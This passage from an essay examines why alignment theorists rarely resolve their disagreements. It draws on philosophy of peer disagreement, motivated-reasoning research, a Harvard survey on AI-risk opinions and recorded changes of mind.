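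There is still some room for agreement on experiments. The machine-learning researcher expected to find a few experiments that both sides would consider about equally informative, and some that MIRI would value more than he did. The participant who had dismissed the question about larger models was interested in a Redwood Research project that trained a model to avoid describing violence, because it might show what the model had learned in place of the concept "nonviolence". The obvious remedy is to have both sides rate a list of possible experiments, then run the ones they both rate highly.

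### Whether an opponent's opinion is evidence

Theorists who cannot agree on a test could still learn from the fact that a capable person disagrees with them. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the view that equally reliable people should give each other's conclusions equal weight. Suppose two friends multiply 5,243,324 by 922 and get different answers. If each would have said beforehand that the other was just as likely to be right, neither should now favor their own answer.

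Although this rule seems to require people to suspend judgment on nearly everything controversial, Elga argues that it does not. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions they have discussed, such as whether humans have souls and how much rights matter in ethics. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to be as reliable as she is on that question, and the rule does not require her to compromise.

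Alignment theorists' views on evolution, goal-seeking and today's models also tend to cluster. In FRI's 2023 study, the question that would most influence each group was whether people like its own members changed their minds. This fits Elga's view that people have reason to defer most to those who agree with them on related questions.

One objection is that Ann assumes she is right about souls and rights, which Beth also disputes. Perhaps she should treat all these disagreements as a single question. Elga answers that once Ann has set aside so much of what she believes, there is no fact about how reliable she would consider Beth. That may be true, but it lets two camps ignore each other forever, each for reasons that depend on its own conclusions. Cocchiaro and Trpin, in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement*, argue that scientists can't escape the pressure to compromise by judging their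 opponents less reliable.

In the multiplication example, the friends trust each other because of their records on *other* sums, which they could check without agreeing on this one. Short-term forecasts can give theorists who disagree about superintelligence a similar basis for trust. Even a question that is nearly useless as a crux can therefore be worth asking, if an opponent's forecast shows good judgment.

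### Answers that come after the decision

While research continues, keeping your own view despite disagreement can be useful. Cocchiaro and Trpin imagine two teams with different theories about the cause of a rare disease. If the teams compromised at once, both might settle on something false, so it may be better for each to pursue its own theory until there is enough evidence to decide between them. By contrast, two friends who disagree about whether a passing car was a Jeep have no more evidence to collect, so they should usually compromise.

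Policymakers often can't wait for the evidence. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London disagreed about how deadly the virus was and whether strict measures would change the number of deaths much in the long run. Governments had to choose their measures while the dispute continued.

This problem is worse in disputes about AI because the subject also changes. FRI's best crux may not resolve until the end of 2030, by which time developers will have trained several more generations of models. In their test, Karnofsky and Soares assumed a training method that companies have since moved beyond. Much of the evidence from the olympiad bet arrived before the bet was resolved.

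Lateness can only partly explain why agreed cruxes rarely settle disputes. A late answer may not affect decisions, but lateness doesn't explain why people still disagree once they have the answer. The remedy for lateness is to choose questions by when they will be resolved and to decide in advance how to respond to the answers. For example, a developer could announce which test result would make it delay a release, so that the result would affect the release even if nobody's theory changed.

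### Loyalty and reputation

Kahneman thinks people believe what those they love and trust believe, without consciously deciding to conform. He spent six or seven years writing a paper with Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. Both had to overcome colleagues' objections to the collaboration. When other researchers failed to reproduce well-known findings in social psychology, the field mostly defended itself, and a president of its professional association called the critics "methodological terrorists".

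Scientists can engage in motivated reasoning, which means reasoning toward the conclusion they want. McDiarmid cites experiments in which scientists rated studies higher when the results supported their own views. Skill may not help, since in some studies of political questions, people who were better with numbers were more biased in evaluating evidence.

McDiarmid's own project gives this explanation limited support. The psychologists did not become more critical of a new study's methods when its result threatened their beliefs, and those personally invested in a finding did not seem to update their beliefs less. Those who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more. But they were answering a survey, mostly about other people's research, and had less to lose than a theorist whose career and friendships depend on a position.

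An experiment with a live audience also looks at first like evidence of entrenched loyalties. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after Soares gave a 13-minute talk on AI risk. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

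| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median rose from 50 to 70 percent. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent gave the same answer both times. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors.

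The simplest explanation for this pattern is that the experts had presumably heard these arguments before, and an argument should move people the first time they hear it but hardly at all the fifth. The pattern also fits the idea that experts have reputations to protect, but the survey was anonymous, so they had little reputation at stake. Nobody had named a crux beforehand, so the study measures persuasion and can't show whether resolving a crux would have moved the experts.

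Accusing people of bias can make matters worse. On one forum, a reader admitted finding Pope and a co-author's writing hard to understand and asked for better ways to engage with it. Another suggested that the difficulty might come from motivated reasoning, since valid criticisms often feel confusing at first. The first reader answered that the admission had already felt vulnerable and that such replies would discourage others from admitting confusion. If loyalty is the problem, private forecasts and neutral judges should help more than public challenges, because they make it easier to concede.

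### Recorded changes of mind

No pair of alignment theorists seems to have agreed on a double crux, seen it resolved, and watched the loser publicly adopt the other's position. Smaller changes of mind are on record. Greenblatt comes closest, since he lowered one of his estimates of scheming mainly because of a property he had named in advance. The machine-learning researcher who expected larger models to generalize worse said plainly that he had been wrong. Fernandez said that talking to Pope had changed his mind "a fair bit", although he still thought alignment by default was unlikely.

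All three changed one part of a larger view without having to join an opposing camp. Greenblatt and the researcher also had something definite to respond to. The same is true of Kahneman and Klein, who agreed on three conditions under which expert intuition deserves trust. They had stopped asking who was right in general and started asking when each of them was right. Klein still admired experts, and Kahneman still enjoyed seeing them fail.

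Another reason the psychologists in McDiarmid's study changed their beliefs substantially is that a replication tests almost exactly the claim in dispute, which left little room for the question to shift. The data also came from independent teams. People also readily change their beliefs when they have done the work themselves, according to *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, in which teams analyzed data on whether religious people report higher well-being. Afterward, 45 percent of the teams found the hypothesis more plausible than before, 10 percent found it less plausible, and 45 percent did not change. But about 74 percent had considered it likely beforehand, compared with about 95 percent afterward, so most teams did not have to reverse their view.

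A dispute can also end without either side conceding. Machuca, in *Disagreement*, considers the prospects for resolving disagreements rationally "rather dim", but he distinguishes disputants reaching a consensus from an onlooker working out which of them is right. Kahneman saw the second kind of resolution in social psychology. The researchers whose findings had failed never conceded, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on that line of work, and it effectively ended.

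Newcomers to alignment also change their minds more easily than experts, as the Harvard event showed. But they did so there after about an hour of talk, with no new experiment, and a good speaker for the other side might have persuaded them of the opposite. An onlooker's change of mind is better evidence when it follows a result that both sides had made firm predictions about beforehand.
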